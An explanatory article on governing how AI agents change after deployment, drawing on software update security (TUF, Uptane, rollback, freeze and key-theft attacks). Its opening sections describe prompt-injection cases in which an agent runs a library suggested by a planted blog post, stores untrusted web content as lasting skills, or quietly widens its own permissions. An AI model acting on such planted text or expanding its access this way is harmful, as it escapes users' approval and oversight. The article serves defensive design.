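# Governing how AI agents modify themselves and acquire tools, using software supply-chain security methods

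## How agents change, and how software updates are attacked

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. Agents often change after they are deployed. They install extensions and rewrite their own notes and instructions, and developers replace the models that agents run on. Any of these changes can alter what an agent does with the permissions it already has.

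Software engineers already face a related problem, because a program that can update itself gives attackers a way to replace it. They have developed ways to check where an update came from, whether anyone altered it on the way and whether a newer one exists. These methods, which are part of software supply-chain security, were designed for updates that one party writes and another installs. An agent may do both, and it is not obvious how much of the protection still applies.

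### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the loop at the core of the harness. The harness gives the model the current state of the task, checks the model's output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the result, repeating these steps until the task counts as complete. The harness also keeps the agent's memory between sessions and holds its permissions, such as which directories the agent may write to and which commands need a person's approval. Developers increasingly train frontier models with particular harnesses, so changing either the model or the harness changes the agent.

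A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call. The common standard for offering tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers put data and functions behind MCP servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. A weather tool might be named "get_weather" and take one input, a location. The model chooses among tools partly by reading the descriptions, so, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, anyone who edits a description changes the agent's behaviour without changing the code or version number. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but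 does not require, that a person can always refuse a tool call.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and may then run the scripts. The full instructions can therefore go unread by the agent for weeks after installation.

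### Three channels of change

The most familiar channel is the extension, which is a skill, a tool server or an ordinary code package written by an outside publisher. The user approves it, or the agent picks it under a general permission the user gave earlier, and the agent then uses it with the user's access. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on running agents, gives the example of an agent booking a trip to a conference in Berlin. The agent searches the web for hotels, finds a blog post claiming that one of them offers a corporate discount through an external service, and downloads and runs a code library the blog suggests. Developers of conventional software declare their libraries in advance and can check them before release, but nobody had vetted this library when the agent went into service.

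Approving an extension also affects later tasks. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) treats installing a skill as a standing authorization, because the agent keeps following the skill's instructions. One of its examples is a skill that removes unused files. The agent works out what counts as "unused" on each run, and may sometimes delete files the user still needs. The instructions can also change, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists silent modification through an update as one way a skill can become malicious.

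An agent can also edit itself, writing a change and then running it, often with no approval in between. At the start of every conversation, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Nous Research's Hermes Agent creates skills from experience and improves them during use. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) covers agents that edit their own code and promote a successor.

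An agent may not be the only author of the changes it makes to itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) notes that an agent may distil a web page, a tool's output or the contents of a code repository into a lasting memory or skill. Whoever wrote the web page then influences the agent's instructions without having published anything that a user could inspect and refuse.

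The remaining channel is a new model, which the model's developer produces. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the operator may approve the change just by entering a model name in a settings file. An operator who downloads the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) decides when to switch and runs the new model on its own machines. In both cases, the model that chooses the agent's actions can change while every prompt, skill and permission stays the same.

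### Permission for an agent that keeps changing

An agent can change after it receives permissions and still keep them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this a moving-target authorization problem, because someone approves one configuration and the next action may come from another. A coding agent that installs an arbitrary package can then do anything the package can do, and a browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to login cookies. The danger grows with prompt injection, in which the model treats text that an outsider planted in a document or web page as an instruction. An injected command to install a tool expands what the agent can do for the rest of the session, whereas one to send an email causes a single unauthorized action.

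Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that has permission to diagnose a failing test. The agent might store untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, replace a local test routine with a skill that uses the network, or hand the next phase to a sub-agent that releases software. If the permission stays in force, the changed agent may inherit access to the repository, the network and the credentials, even though the user evaluated only the agent before the change.

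One remedy is to bind an agent's permissions to an exact description of it. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying credentials to a cryptographic fingerprint of the system prompt, model identifier, tool list and memory, so that any change cancels the credentials and forces a new approval. The difficulty is deciding how much the fingerprint should cover. Zhang and Zhang observe that a fingerprint of the agent's entire state also rejects many harmless changes. A fingerprint of the tool list alone misses a new instruction or a new model, and even an unchanged tool entry may call a different program on a remote server. No fingerprint of the components detects a change of task, yet an agent that moves from testing code to publishing it can do far more damage even if all its components stay the same.

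Zhang and Zhang therefore separate the decision about whether a grant survives a change from the decision about which permissions are active. When the user approves a grant, it fixes a list of the kinds of change it may survive and a ceiling B, the set of effects it can ever permit. A change outside the list suspends the grant. Within the ceiling, active permissions may shrink freely but may grow only on specified evidence, and a monitor always removes anything outside B from a proposed set of permissions. The guarantee depends on the monitor intercepting every protected action, never underestimating an action's effects and staying out of the agent's control. This is a formal model, and Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often permissions go stale in practice.

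### Publishers, registries and clients

Checking whether a component has changed is routine in software distribution. The three main parties are the publisher that releases a component, the registry that distributes it, and the client that fetches and checks it. For example, if a company uploads an invoice-reading skill to a public site and an agent's installer downloads it, the company is the publisher, the site is the registry, and the installer is the client.

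A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. With a good hash function, finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. Changing "ask before paying" to "pay" in the skill's instructions therefore changes its hash. A digital signature ties a file to a key. The company signs the skill with a private key that it keeps secret, and any client can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone at the registry adds a line to the skill, the check fails, because that person doesn't have the private key needed to sign the altered file.

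Pinning means accepting only one exact version, identified by its hash, or only one named key. A team that has reviewed version 6 of the invoice skill can record its hash and refuse everything else. Package managers, the programs that install and update software, often do something similar with a lockfile, a record of the exact versions in use. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) reports that every manager in the study except Gradle records hashes in the lockfile and can check later downloads against them. Pinning blocks repairs as well as tampering until someone changes the pin.

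### Attacks that need no key

Signature checks alone do not secure software updates. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers for Linux and BSD systems and found all ten vulnerable to an attacker who could answer a client's requests but held no trusted signing key. This attacker had old signed packages, which are easy to collect from outdated servers, and could exploit flaws in some of them, but knew of no flaw in the latest version of any package.

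The researchers easily got into a position to answer requests. Most popular Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) relied on mirrors, which are copies of the registry run by outside organizations. The researchers invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, and an administrator, Jeremy Martin, and leased a server for $200 a month. All five distributions they tried (Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE) added the server to their official mirror lists, and military and government computers were among those that connected to it. Fedora also let a mirror's administrator choose a range of internet addresses whose computers would be sent to that mirror, so an attacker could have targeted a single organization.

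The attacks below include those that Cappos and colleagues described and others from the *Security* page of The Update Framework, a later design for secure updates. In the examples, version 7 of the invoice skill is current, and version 5 has a known flaw that leaks passwords.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback (or replay) | Serves an older, validly signed version | The client has seen version 7 but accepts version 5 |
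| Freeze | Keeps serving information the client has already seen | A client on version 5 never learns that version 7 exists |
| Mix-and-match | Combines files that were never in the registry together | Version 7 arrives with a library from two years earlier |
| Fast-forward | Inflates the recorded version number | The client records version 9,000,000 and then rejects the genuine version 8 |
| Extraneous dependency | Makes unrelated software look necessary | The skill appears to need a chat program with a known flaw |
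| Endless data | Answers a download request with a stream that never stops | The client's disk fills up and the system crashes |
| Wrong software | Sends a trusted file other than the one requested | The client asks for the invoice skill and gets a signed file-deletion skill |

A signature check uses the public key, the file and the signature, but not the date. Version 5 passed on the day the company signed it, and it still passes after everyone has learned of the flaw. *Attacks on Package Managers*, the University of Arizona researchers' plain-language account of their work, describes signed packages as "essentially trusted forever". Rollback and freeze attacks therefore need only genuine files. For example, Debian once distributed a version of OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, with a security flaw. A mirror that kept sending the old signed package list could keep a client on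 that version, and every signature would be valid.

Rollback and freeze attacks need different defences. Against rollback, a client can remember the newest list it has seen and refuse anything older. A frozen list passes this check because it is as new as the one the client remembers. To limit how long a freeze can last, the publisher has to give each list an expiry time, after which clients refuse to use it, and regularly sign a new one even when nothing has changed. Cappos and colleagues considered this feasible because one small file, the root metadata, can hold the hashes of all the other lists. If lists expire after a week, an attacker can still hide a repair for up to a week.

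The damage also depended on which files were signed. Three of the ten package managers checked no signatures, so a hostile mirror could give their users any program. YUM and urpmi relied on signatures inside packages but left the lists describing them unprotected, so an attacker could forge a list and have a flawed package installed alongside a sound one. APT, APT-RPM and YaST supported signed root metadata, so an attacker had to replay the whole registry as it stood at one earlier time. All ten were vulnerable to freeze and endless-data attacks.

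The researchers roughly estimated how many clients an attacker could compromise, using 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and assuming the attacker could exploit 25 old package versions. They estimated fewer than 500 compromised clients if the attacker had to replay a complete snapshot, around 900 if the attacker could mix versions, and about four times as many again with the weakest package managers. With signed root metadata and defences against both rollback and freeze attacks, the estimate was zero. The researchers chose the vulnerable versions at random because they lacked better data. The estimates of 500 and 900 are upper limits, since most package managers refuse to downgrade an installed package and the logs did not separate new installations from updates.

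Rejecting lower version numbers defends against rollback but exposes the client to a fast-forward attack. If an attacker gets the client to accept a very high version number, the client will then reject genuine updates because their numbers are lower. When the publisher signs the version numbers, the attacker needs a signing key to inflate them. The 2008 study assumed an attacker without a key.

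## The Update Framework: surviving stolen keys, rollback and freeze

In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that Fedora, a Linux distribution, used to sign its software. The signing key had a passphrase, but Fedora's staff typed it in on that server, where the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one. This offered no protection if the intruder already had the old key. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed that its key never left the special hardware that held it, but it had no secure way to make users' computers stop trusting the malicious packages.

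In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) designed The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for the anonymity software Tor. The attackers in the 2008 study of package managers held no trusted key, but the attacker TUF is designed to resist has at least one and may collect more over time. This attacker can also answer a client's requests. The attacker succeeds if the client installs, or keeps, anything other than the newest version. An attacker holding back an update also wants the client not to notice.

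Samuel and colleagues consider a key compromised if attackers can get arbitrary files signed with it, because for an update system this ability is "indistinguishable from possession of the key". By this rule, Red Hat's key was compromised even if nobody ever copied it. Hardware that prevents copying still helps, because an intruder can't go on signing after losing access to the machine, but it does nothing about files the intruder has already signed.

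### Content, timeliness and repository state

A client has to authenticate an update's content, its timeliness, and the state of the repository. A client that doesn't check the content may install malicious software. One that can't check timeliness, meaning whether an update is the newest available, is open to a freeze attack. One that can't check repository state, meaning the set of files the registry offered at one moment, is open to a mix-and-match attack.

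Most of the update systems that Samuel and colleagues surveyed authenticated content in some way, but none used signed files to establish that it was current. Some relied instead on an encrypted connection to the server, using SSL, the forerunner of TLS. This is weak because the server must keep its private key in memory while exposed to the public internet, and because the client trusts many outside certificate authorities, any of which could issue a certificate to the wrong party. VeriSign, one such authority, once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there.

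### Four roles and their keys

TUF divides signing among four roles. Each has its own keys and signs its own metadata file, which describes other files or keys. Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability that someone steals it multiplied by the damage the thief could do. A key that a server uses every hour is easy to steal, so TUF gives it little power. The most powerful keys stay offline, and people rarely use them.

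The table uses invented numbers for a company that runs a registry for its invoice skill.

| Role | Contents of its file | Key storage | Signatures needed | Lifetime of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and threshold for every role, including root | Offline | 3 of 5 | 365 days |
| Targets | The name, length and hash of each file that clients may install | Offline | 2 of 3 | 90 days |
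| Snapshot ("release" in 2010) | The current version number of each targets file, and usually its hash | Offline if practical | 1 of 1 | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | Online | 1 of 1 | 1 day |

TUF's root file lists keys, whereas "root metadata" in the 2008 study meant the file holding the hashes of all the other lists. The targets file covers the content of updates, the snapshot file covers repository state, and the timestamp file covers timeliness.

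The timestamp key has to be online because a server must sign a new timestamp file every day, even when nothing has changed. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp and snapshot files are separate. Clients download the timestamp file every time they check for updates, so it has to be small, whereas the snapshot file grows with the registry. Separating them also lets the publisher keep the snapshot key offline.

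Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles and consider a single key enough for the other two. Even a 2-of-2 rule helps a small project. The keys must be kept in different places, though, because if the company stores all five root keys on one laptop under one password, a thief who takes the laptop has them all. Samuel and colleagues also suggest generating the keys with different algorithms and different software, because several widely used programs have produced keys that attackers could guess.

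### The client's checks, in order

Suppose an agent's installer hasn't checked for updates in several months and now wants the newest invoice skill. Under the current specification of The Update Framework, the client first records the time and uses that reading for every expiry check, so that a file can't expire halfway through the update. It then loads the newest root file it has stored, which on a new installation is the one that came with the installer.

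If this is root file 4, the client asks for number 5, then number 6, and so on until there are no more. Each new root file needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous file and enough from the keys in the new one. For example, root 4 might name keys A, B, C, D and E. If the company suspects that someone has copied E, it writes root 5, which replaces E with F. Signatures from A, B and C are enough, because they meet the threshold of three in both files. If signatures from the old keys weren't required, an attacker could write a root file naming their own keys. The signatures from the new keys confirm that enough of their holders can sign, so the company doesn't lock itself out by listing wrong keys.

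The client accepts a root file only if its version number is the next in the sequence, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old root file or skipping ahead to a later one. The client accepts intermediate files even if they have expired, because a computer that has been offline for two years has to go through old root files to reach the current one. The registry therefore has to keep every root file it has ever published. The client checks the expiry date of only the last root file, and if that date has passed, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack.

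Next, the client checks the timestamp file's signature against the key in the root file, which stops forgeries, and compares the file's version number with the one in storage. A lower number means a rollback attack. An equal number means that nothing has changed, and the client stops without an error. If the number is higher, the client goes on to check the expiry date to detect a freeze. Because the specification puts the expiry check last, a client that finds an equal number never reaches it. That client also has to check the date on its stored copy, or an attacker could replay the same timestamp file indefinitely.

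The client then downloads the snapshot file, compares its hash and version number with those in the timestamp file, and checks its signature. Next, it compares the new snapshot with the stored one. Every targets file in the stored snapshot must still be listed, with a version number no lower than before. If files could disappear, an attacker could remove an entry and restore it later with a lower version number. Finally, the client checks that the new snapshot has not expired.

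The client checks that the targets file's hash and version number match the snapshot, that the file is signed with two of the three keys, and that it has not expired. Matching against the snapshot stops mix-and-match attacks, because the client accepts only the targets files that the snapshot lists.

The client then looks up the skill's name in the targets file, downloads no more than the listed number of bytes, and compares the file's hash with the listed one. The length limit defeats an endless-data attack, and looking up the name prevents an attacker from sending some other signed file. The installer can access the skill only after all these checks succeed.

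Leaving out one comparison can undo much of this protection. go-tuf, a TUF library in the Go programming language, once compared the version numbers of new files with zero instead of with the stored numbers, so the rollback check always passed, according to AVID, a database of AI-related vulnerabilities. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) reports that later versions of go-tuf accepted a threshold of zero signatures, which turned off signature checking. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tough package* lists a 2021 flaw in Amazon's library tough that let the holder of one key meet a threshold meant for several people by producing several signatures. Amazon's developers fixed it, but OSV's *CVE-2026-6966* (2026) describes a similar flaw in another part of the library, where duplicating one valid signature was enough to meet the threshold.

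A more obscure problem affected Morphir, an open-source project whose rules for releasing its tools build on TUF. Some characters can be encoded in two ways, such as "é", which can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. Morphir's signing method converted both to one standard form before signing, so two files with different bytes could share a valid signature. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* explains that a thief with the snapshot and timestamp keys could have used this to serve a targets file that differed from the one the publisher had signed. Since November 2026, Morphir's rules have required clients to reject any text that is not already in the standard form.

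### What a thief can do with each set of keys

The table below restates the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, using the current role names and the company's invented lifetimes. In every row, the attacker can also answer the client's requests. "Targets" means two of the three targets keys, and "root" means three of the five root keys. A thief with fewer keys than the threshold can't use them, and the company can replace the stolen keys by publishing a new root file.

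| Keys the thief has | Can install a malicious file? | Longest unnoticed freeze | Can mix files from different dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 day | No |
| Snapshot | No | 1 day | No |
| Targets | No | 1 day | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | 1 day | No |
| Timestamp | No | 7 days | No |
| Timestamp and targets | No | 7 days | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | 90 days | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | 365 days | Yes |
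| Root | Yes | No limit | Yes |

The limits on a freeze come from the files' expiry dates. Suppose the company signs all four files on 1 March and publishes an urgent repair on 2 March. An attacker without keys can replay the old timestamp file until it expires on 2 March. An attacker with the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp file every day that points to the old snapshot. The client accepts these files until the old snapshot expires on 8 March. If the attacker also has the snapshot key, the freeze can last until the old targets file expires on 30 May. If the attacker has the targets keys as well, only the root file's expiry date limits the freeze.

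These are maximum times. If the old targets file had only ten days left when the attack began, the freeze would end after ten days, even if the snapshot key allowed a longer one. The limits still apply after the company discovers the theft. The company can immediately publish a root file with new keys, but an attacker who answers the client's requests can withhold that file too. A client that reaches an honest mirror gets the new root file at its next update.

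A freeze limit is the time until the client detects the attack, and the repair may take much longer to arrive. After 2 March, a client attacked by someone without keys will have detected that something is wrong, but it still runs the flawed skill because no signature scheme can force an attacker who controls the connection to deliver the repair.

The table also shows why it matters to keep the snapshot key away from the timestamp key. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal, and stealing it alone adds at most six days to a freeze. Many registries publish too often for anyone to sign each snapshot by hand, so they put both keys on one server. If a company does the same, a thief who breaks into that server gets both keys, and the limit on a freeze rises from 7 days to 90. A company that automates its snapshots can compensate by giving the targets file a shorter lifetime, but it must then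 take the offline targets keys out of storage more often.

Automation also weakens the "No" in the row for targets keys. The thief can sign a targets file that lists a malicious skill, but clients reject the file unless the current snapshot lists it. If the company's server automatically makes a snapshot of every correctly signed targets file, the thief only has to upload one. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have nearly full responsibility for content. Their rule about stolen keys implies the same thing, because anyone who can send files to a server that signs whatever it receives can in effect use its key.

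Morphir's recommended lifetimes are close to the invented ones, at 24 hours for the timestamp file, 7 days for the snapshot, 30 days for targets and 366 days for root. Samuel and colleagues considered several years reasonable for a root file. With a long lifetime, the root keys are used less often, and clients that rarely connect are less likely to find their root file expired.

If a thief gets three root keys, the company cannot recover securely through TUF. The thief can sign a root file that replaces every key, and clients will accept it. The company then has to deliver a new root file another way, such as in a new installer. The TUF specification advises assuming that the thief has already installed malware on the affected machines.

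### Recovering from a fast-forward attack

A thief with the timestamp key can carry out a fast-forward attack, for example by signing version 9,000,000 of the timestamp file when the company has only reached version 902. Clients then reject the company's genuine version 903. The same can happen with the version numbers in a snapshot file.

To recover, the company replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys in a new root file. When a client sees that either key has changed, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the inflated version numbers. It then accepts version 903. Deleting the stored numbers doesn't allow rollback attacks, because the client rejects the thief's old files, which are signed with keys that the new root file no longer lists.

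Someone who steals keys gains little from a fast-forward attack if recovery works. Anyone who can intercept the client's requests can already block updates by not answering them. The attack is worse only because updates stay blocked after the attacker has gone.

### Returning to an old version on purpose

Sometimes a publisher wants clients to return to an earlier version of its software. Suppose version 7 of the invoice skill misreads totals in foreign currencies, and the company wants clients to use version 6 while it works on a repair. If an attacker sent version 6 to a client, that would be a rollback attack, and the client would refuse it. The company can still move clients back to version 6 because TUF compares the version numbers of metadata files and ignores those of the software.

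Targets file 41 lists the skill with the hash of version 7. The company writes targets file 42, which lists the skill with the hash of version 6, and two of the three key holders sign it. The company then signs a new snapshot that lists targets file 42 and a new timestamp file that points to this snapshot. All three metadata files have higher version numbers than the ones they replace, so the client's rollback checks pass and it downloads version 6 of the skill.

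Restoring old files is also part of recovery after a break-in. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a TUF design for PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. If attackers have used PyPI's keys, the administrators compare all files with the last known good snapshot and may restore earlier versions of files that don't match. They then raise the metadata version numbers and sign everything again.

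The program that uses TUF may have its own rules about versions. An installer may refuse to downgrade if a package's own version field goes from 7 to 6. Morphir goes further and never reactivates a revoked release or lets a publisher put different bytes under an existing version number. Under those rules, the company would have to publish the old code as version 8. Either way, the client treats a reversal as legitimate if enough of the right people signed it, and cannot check whether going back was wise.

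### Registries that anyone can publish to

A company that publishes one skill can sign every release by hand. But community registries like PyPI let any developer publish new software immediately, and developers create dozens of new projects a day. An administrator can't fetch an offline key for each one, so many of these registries sign everything with an online key. An attacker who breaks in can then replace any package.

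TUF allows the targets role to delegate by listing other keys in its file, along with the files those keys may sign for. PyPI could delegate every file whose name begins with "Django-" to the developers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, who would sign with their own keys. But if PyPI signs the list of delegations with an online key, an attacker who breaks in can assign Django to a new key and use it to sign malicious packages.

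*Diplomat* (Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2016) combines online and offline keys to get around this. It adds two rules. Clients read delegations in order, and earlier ones take precedence. A delegation can also be terminating, which means that if it covers a package, the client ignores later delegations for that package, even if the delegated key has not signed it.

The most secure arrangement in *Diplomat* divides a registry's projects into three groups, which clients search in this order:

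- Claimed projects, whose developers sign their own packages. An offline key signs the list of these developers' keys.
- Rarely updated projects, whose packages the administrators sign directly with an offline key.
- New projects, for which an online key assigns each project to its developer's key.

The delegations for claimed and rarely updated projects are terminating, so an attacker who steals the online key can tamper with new projects but not with Django. Every few weeks the administrators move the new projects into the claimed group and sign the longer list with the offline key. A rarely updated project, however, has to wait for an administrator before it can publish anything. *Diplomat* also offers a less strict option in which the registry signs for these projects with an online key. This removes the delay but leaves their users exposed to a break-in.

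*Diplomat* estimated the benefit using a log of requests to PyPI from 21 March to 19 April 2014. It assumed that an attacker controlled the registry undetected for the whole month, and counted a user as protected if the attacker could not have altered any package the user downloaded. The strictest arrangement protected over 99% of users. The more relaxed one protected 73% if the developers of the most popular 1% of projects (406 projects) signed their packages, and 96% if those of the top 10% did.

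These estimates assume that developers sign their packages. At the time, only 4% of PyPI's projects listed a signature, and 0.7% of users downloaded signatures to check them. The estimates also cover only a break-in at the registry. If someone steals the Django developers' own keys, delegation limits the damage to Django, but Django's users may still get a malicious package.

The design in *PEP 458*, which the Python community has accepted, is more modest than either of these. PyPI signs all packages with an online key, and developers don't have to do anything. This protects users against hostile mirrors and the delivery networks that copy PyPI's files around the world, but not against someone who has broken into PyPI itself. A separate proposal, PEP 480, would let developers sign packages themselves.

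### The cost of preventing rollback

A client can detect a rollback only if it has a recent version number to compare against. It has one for installed software, but not for the invoice skill if its user first installs that skill next month. An attacker who controls the registry could then offer version 5, with its password leak. To prevent this, the client has to track every project in the registry, including those its user may never install.

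In early versions of TUF, that required large downloads. The snapshot file listed hashes, and each project's version number was in a separate file signed by the project's developers, so the client had to download all of those files. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017), in *Mercury*, calculated the size of these downloads on PyPI, using requests from the same month in 2014, when the registry had nearly 60,000 projects. A returning user would have downloaded 2.1 MB of metadata after a month, or 3.2 times the size of an average package. A new user would have started by downloading 20 MB, about thirty times the average package size.

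*Mercury* puts the version numbers in the snapshot file, where one signature covers them all and clients need to download only the changes. This reduces the snapshot download to 23 KB for a user returning after a month, or 3.5% of an average package, and to 319 KB for a new user. TUF has since adopted this method.

The savings come from trusting the registry's online key for the version numbers, where clients previously relied on the developers' signatures. A thief with that key can carry out a fast-forward attack, for which TUF has the recovery procedure described above. The thief still can't lower a number that a client has already seen, but can hide versions published in February from a client that last connected in January. *Mercury* offers an optional defence, in which the administrators sign a snapshot with an offline key every month and clients refuse anything older. Docker and Flynn,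 two early users of the system, left this out because managing the extra keys was too much work and because, if an administrator forgot to sign one month, clients would wrongly treat the missing snapshot as an attack.

If the snapshot lists version numbers without hashes, a thief with a project's signing keys can write a malicious project file with the same version number as the genuine one, and a hostile mirror can swap the two while the snapshot still matches. The "No" for targets keys in the compromise table assumes that the snapshot includes hashes, which the current specification makes optional. Including them on PyPI would have raised the monthly overhead from 3.5% to 24% of the size of an average package. That increase is large for a registry of PyPI's size, but the overhead would be almost nothing for a company with one skill.

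By November 2019 PyPI had over two million files to list. *PEP 458* proposes sorting them into 16,384 groups by hash, so a client downloads only the lists for the groups it needs. The estimated overhead was 5 to 9% of an average download for returning users and 69% for new ones.

### What TUF takes for granted

Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes for managing its code are secure, and call these processes important but outside the scope of an update system. Suppose an employee adds a line to the invoice skill that sends copies of invoices to a competitor. Two coworkers with targets keys see nothing wrong and sign the release. Every check then succeeds and the client installs the release, because TUF treats the files it delivers as opaque and doesn't examine what they do.

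TUF also requires the client to have a genuine root file before its first update, and that file usually comes with the installer. A user who downloads a tampered installer may get the attacker's root file, and all later checks would then use the attacker's keys. The specification states that TUF does not secure the installation of arbitrary new software, and that people need other means to verify files they download by hand. TUF does not help users decide which publishers to trust, so it will deliver a malicious publisher's skill as long as the copy is authentic.

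The client checks expiry dates against its own clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set that clock back, for instance by tampering with an insecure time server, may be able to prolong a freeze. The specification still lists wrong clocks as an open question, because many users' computers are set to the wrong time.

When a check fails, TUF reports the problem, and the application decides whether to stop, warn the user, try another mirror or carry on. Under Morphir's rules, expired metadata blocks new installations, but installed programs keep working unless the client has learned that the publisher revoked them. For pip, the usual installer for Python packages, *PEP 458* recommends an option that turns verification off, in case an unforeseen fault stops people from installing anything. It suggests a deliberately long name, "--unsafely-disable-package-verification", so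 that users understand the risk.

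## Uptane: updating a car when one of its own computers may be hostile

TUF relies on the client to run its checks correctly. A car is harder to protect because it contains many clients, and an attacker may already control one of them. These clients are small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run the brakes, the engine, the door locks and much else. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at more than 100 per car. To adapt TUF to cars, researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute designed Uptane in consultation with the US car industry.

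### Why TUF was not enough

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) first tries a straightforward adaptation of TUF and finds that an attacker on the car's internal network could make the car fail without stealing any keys. Some ECUs have room for only one copy of their software, so an attacker who sends junk data overwrites the working copy. The ECU then detects that the hash is wrong but has nothing left to run. An attacker could also deliver new software to one ECU and hold back the matching software for another, leaving the car with incompatible versions. And because ECUs usually lack a reliable clock, they may not detect that a file has expired.

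An attacker can get onto a car's internal network fairly easily. Engineers designed these networks for efficiency and included no security features, as Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) explain in their *Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. An attacker who takes over one ECU, for example through Bluetooth or the entertainment system, can read, drop and forge messages between the others. Thieves have stolen cars by injecting forged messages.

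ECUs also differ greatly in computing power, and the weakest can reasonably check only one signature per update. Two cars of the same model may need different software because one owner paid for extra features, so someone has to decide what each car should install.

### Two repositories that must agree

Uptane has two repositories, each with its own four TUF roles. The image repository holds software images and signed metadata about them. People run it, sign its root and targets files with offline keys, and might update it only every two weeks or every month. The carmaker can delegate signing to its suppliers, so the company that makes the brake ECU can sign the brake software.

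The director repository selects the images each car should install. It is automated and has a database of the ECUs in every car. When a car requests updates, the director signs a new list that matches each ECU's serial number with an image. Signing on demand requires online keys for every role except root, but it lets the carmaker stop distributing a faulty version at once, without anyone fetching an offline key.

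An ECU that runs every check installs an image only if both repositories list it with the same name, length and hashes. Someone who steals the director's online keys can therefore choose only among images that the image repository has also signed, but can still do harm by telling ECUs to install images that don't work together.

The thief might also tell an ECU to install an old image with a known flaw. To prevent this, the Uptane standard recommends giving each image a release counter, which both repositories must list identically. An ECU refuses any image with a lower counter than its current image has. The director can't raise an old image's counter, because the image repository's signers do that with their offline keys. To return to an old version, a carmaker has to take those keys out of storage.

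A thief with the image repository's keys can sign a malicious image, but cars won't install it unless the director lists it too. Uptane's deployment guidance still treats this theft as more serious than theft of the director's keys, and warns that the thief could tamper with images undetected. For instance, if the carmaker unknowingly adds the malicious image to the director's database, the two repositories will agree.

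### An update from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker wants to move a car's brake ECU from version 12 of its software to version 13. One ECU, the primary, downloads updates for the others, which are called secondaries. The update goes through six steps:

1. Each ECU signs a version report with its own key. The report gives the ECU's serial number, the name, length and hashes of its installed image, the latest time it knows, any attack it has detected, and a number that changes every cycle. The primary combines the reports into a vehicle version manifest, signs it and sends it to the director.
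2. The director compares the manifest with its database. It should check that no ECU is missing, that the signatures are genuine and that no report reuses an old number.
3. The director sees that the brake ECU has version 12, checks that version 13 is compatible with the car's other software, and signs the instructions.
4. The primary gets the current time and runs TUF's checks on the director's metadata. If there is something new to install, it does the same for the image repository and compares the two. It also looks for instructions that list an ECU twice or list one that isn't in the car.
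5. The primary downloads the image, checks its hash, and passes the time, metadata and image to the brake ECU. The brake ECU repeats the checks, because an attacker may control the primary.
6. The brake ECU installs the image when it is safe to do so, such as when the car is parked, and signs a new version report. If a check fails, it skips the installation and goes straight to the report.

### ECUs too weak to check everything

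The brake ECU in this example performs full verification, checking the metadata from both repositories. The standard requires this of primaries and recommends it for secondaries. A secondary that is too weak for this may perform partial verification, which requires checking only the time and the director's targets file. The standard doesn't allow over-the-air updates for an ECU that can do neither.

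An ECU that uses partial verification doesn't require the two repositories to agree, so an attacker who has the director's targets key and access to the car's network can install any software on it. Lorch and colleagues point out that an honest primary doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send the forged files straight to the secondary.

The table combines their analysis with that of Kuppusamy and colleagues. It assumes that the attacker can also send messages inside the car and that the carmaker uses release counters.

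| Keys the attacker has | ECU with full verification | ECU with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attacker can block updates | Attacker can block updates |
| Image repository | Rejects a malicious image unless the director lists it | Rejects a malicious image unless the director lists it |
| Director's online keys | Attacker can order incompatible combinations of genuine images | Attacker can install any software |
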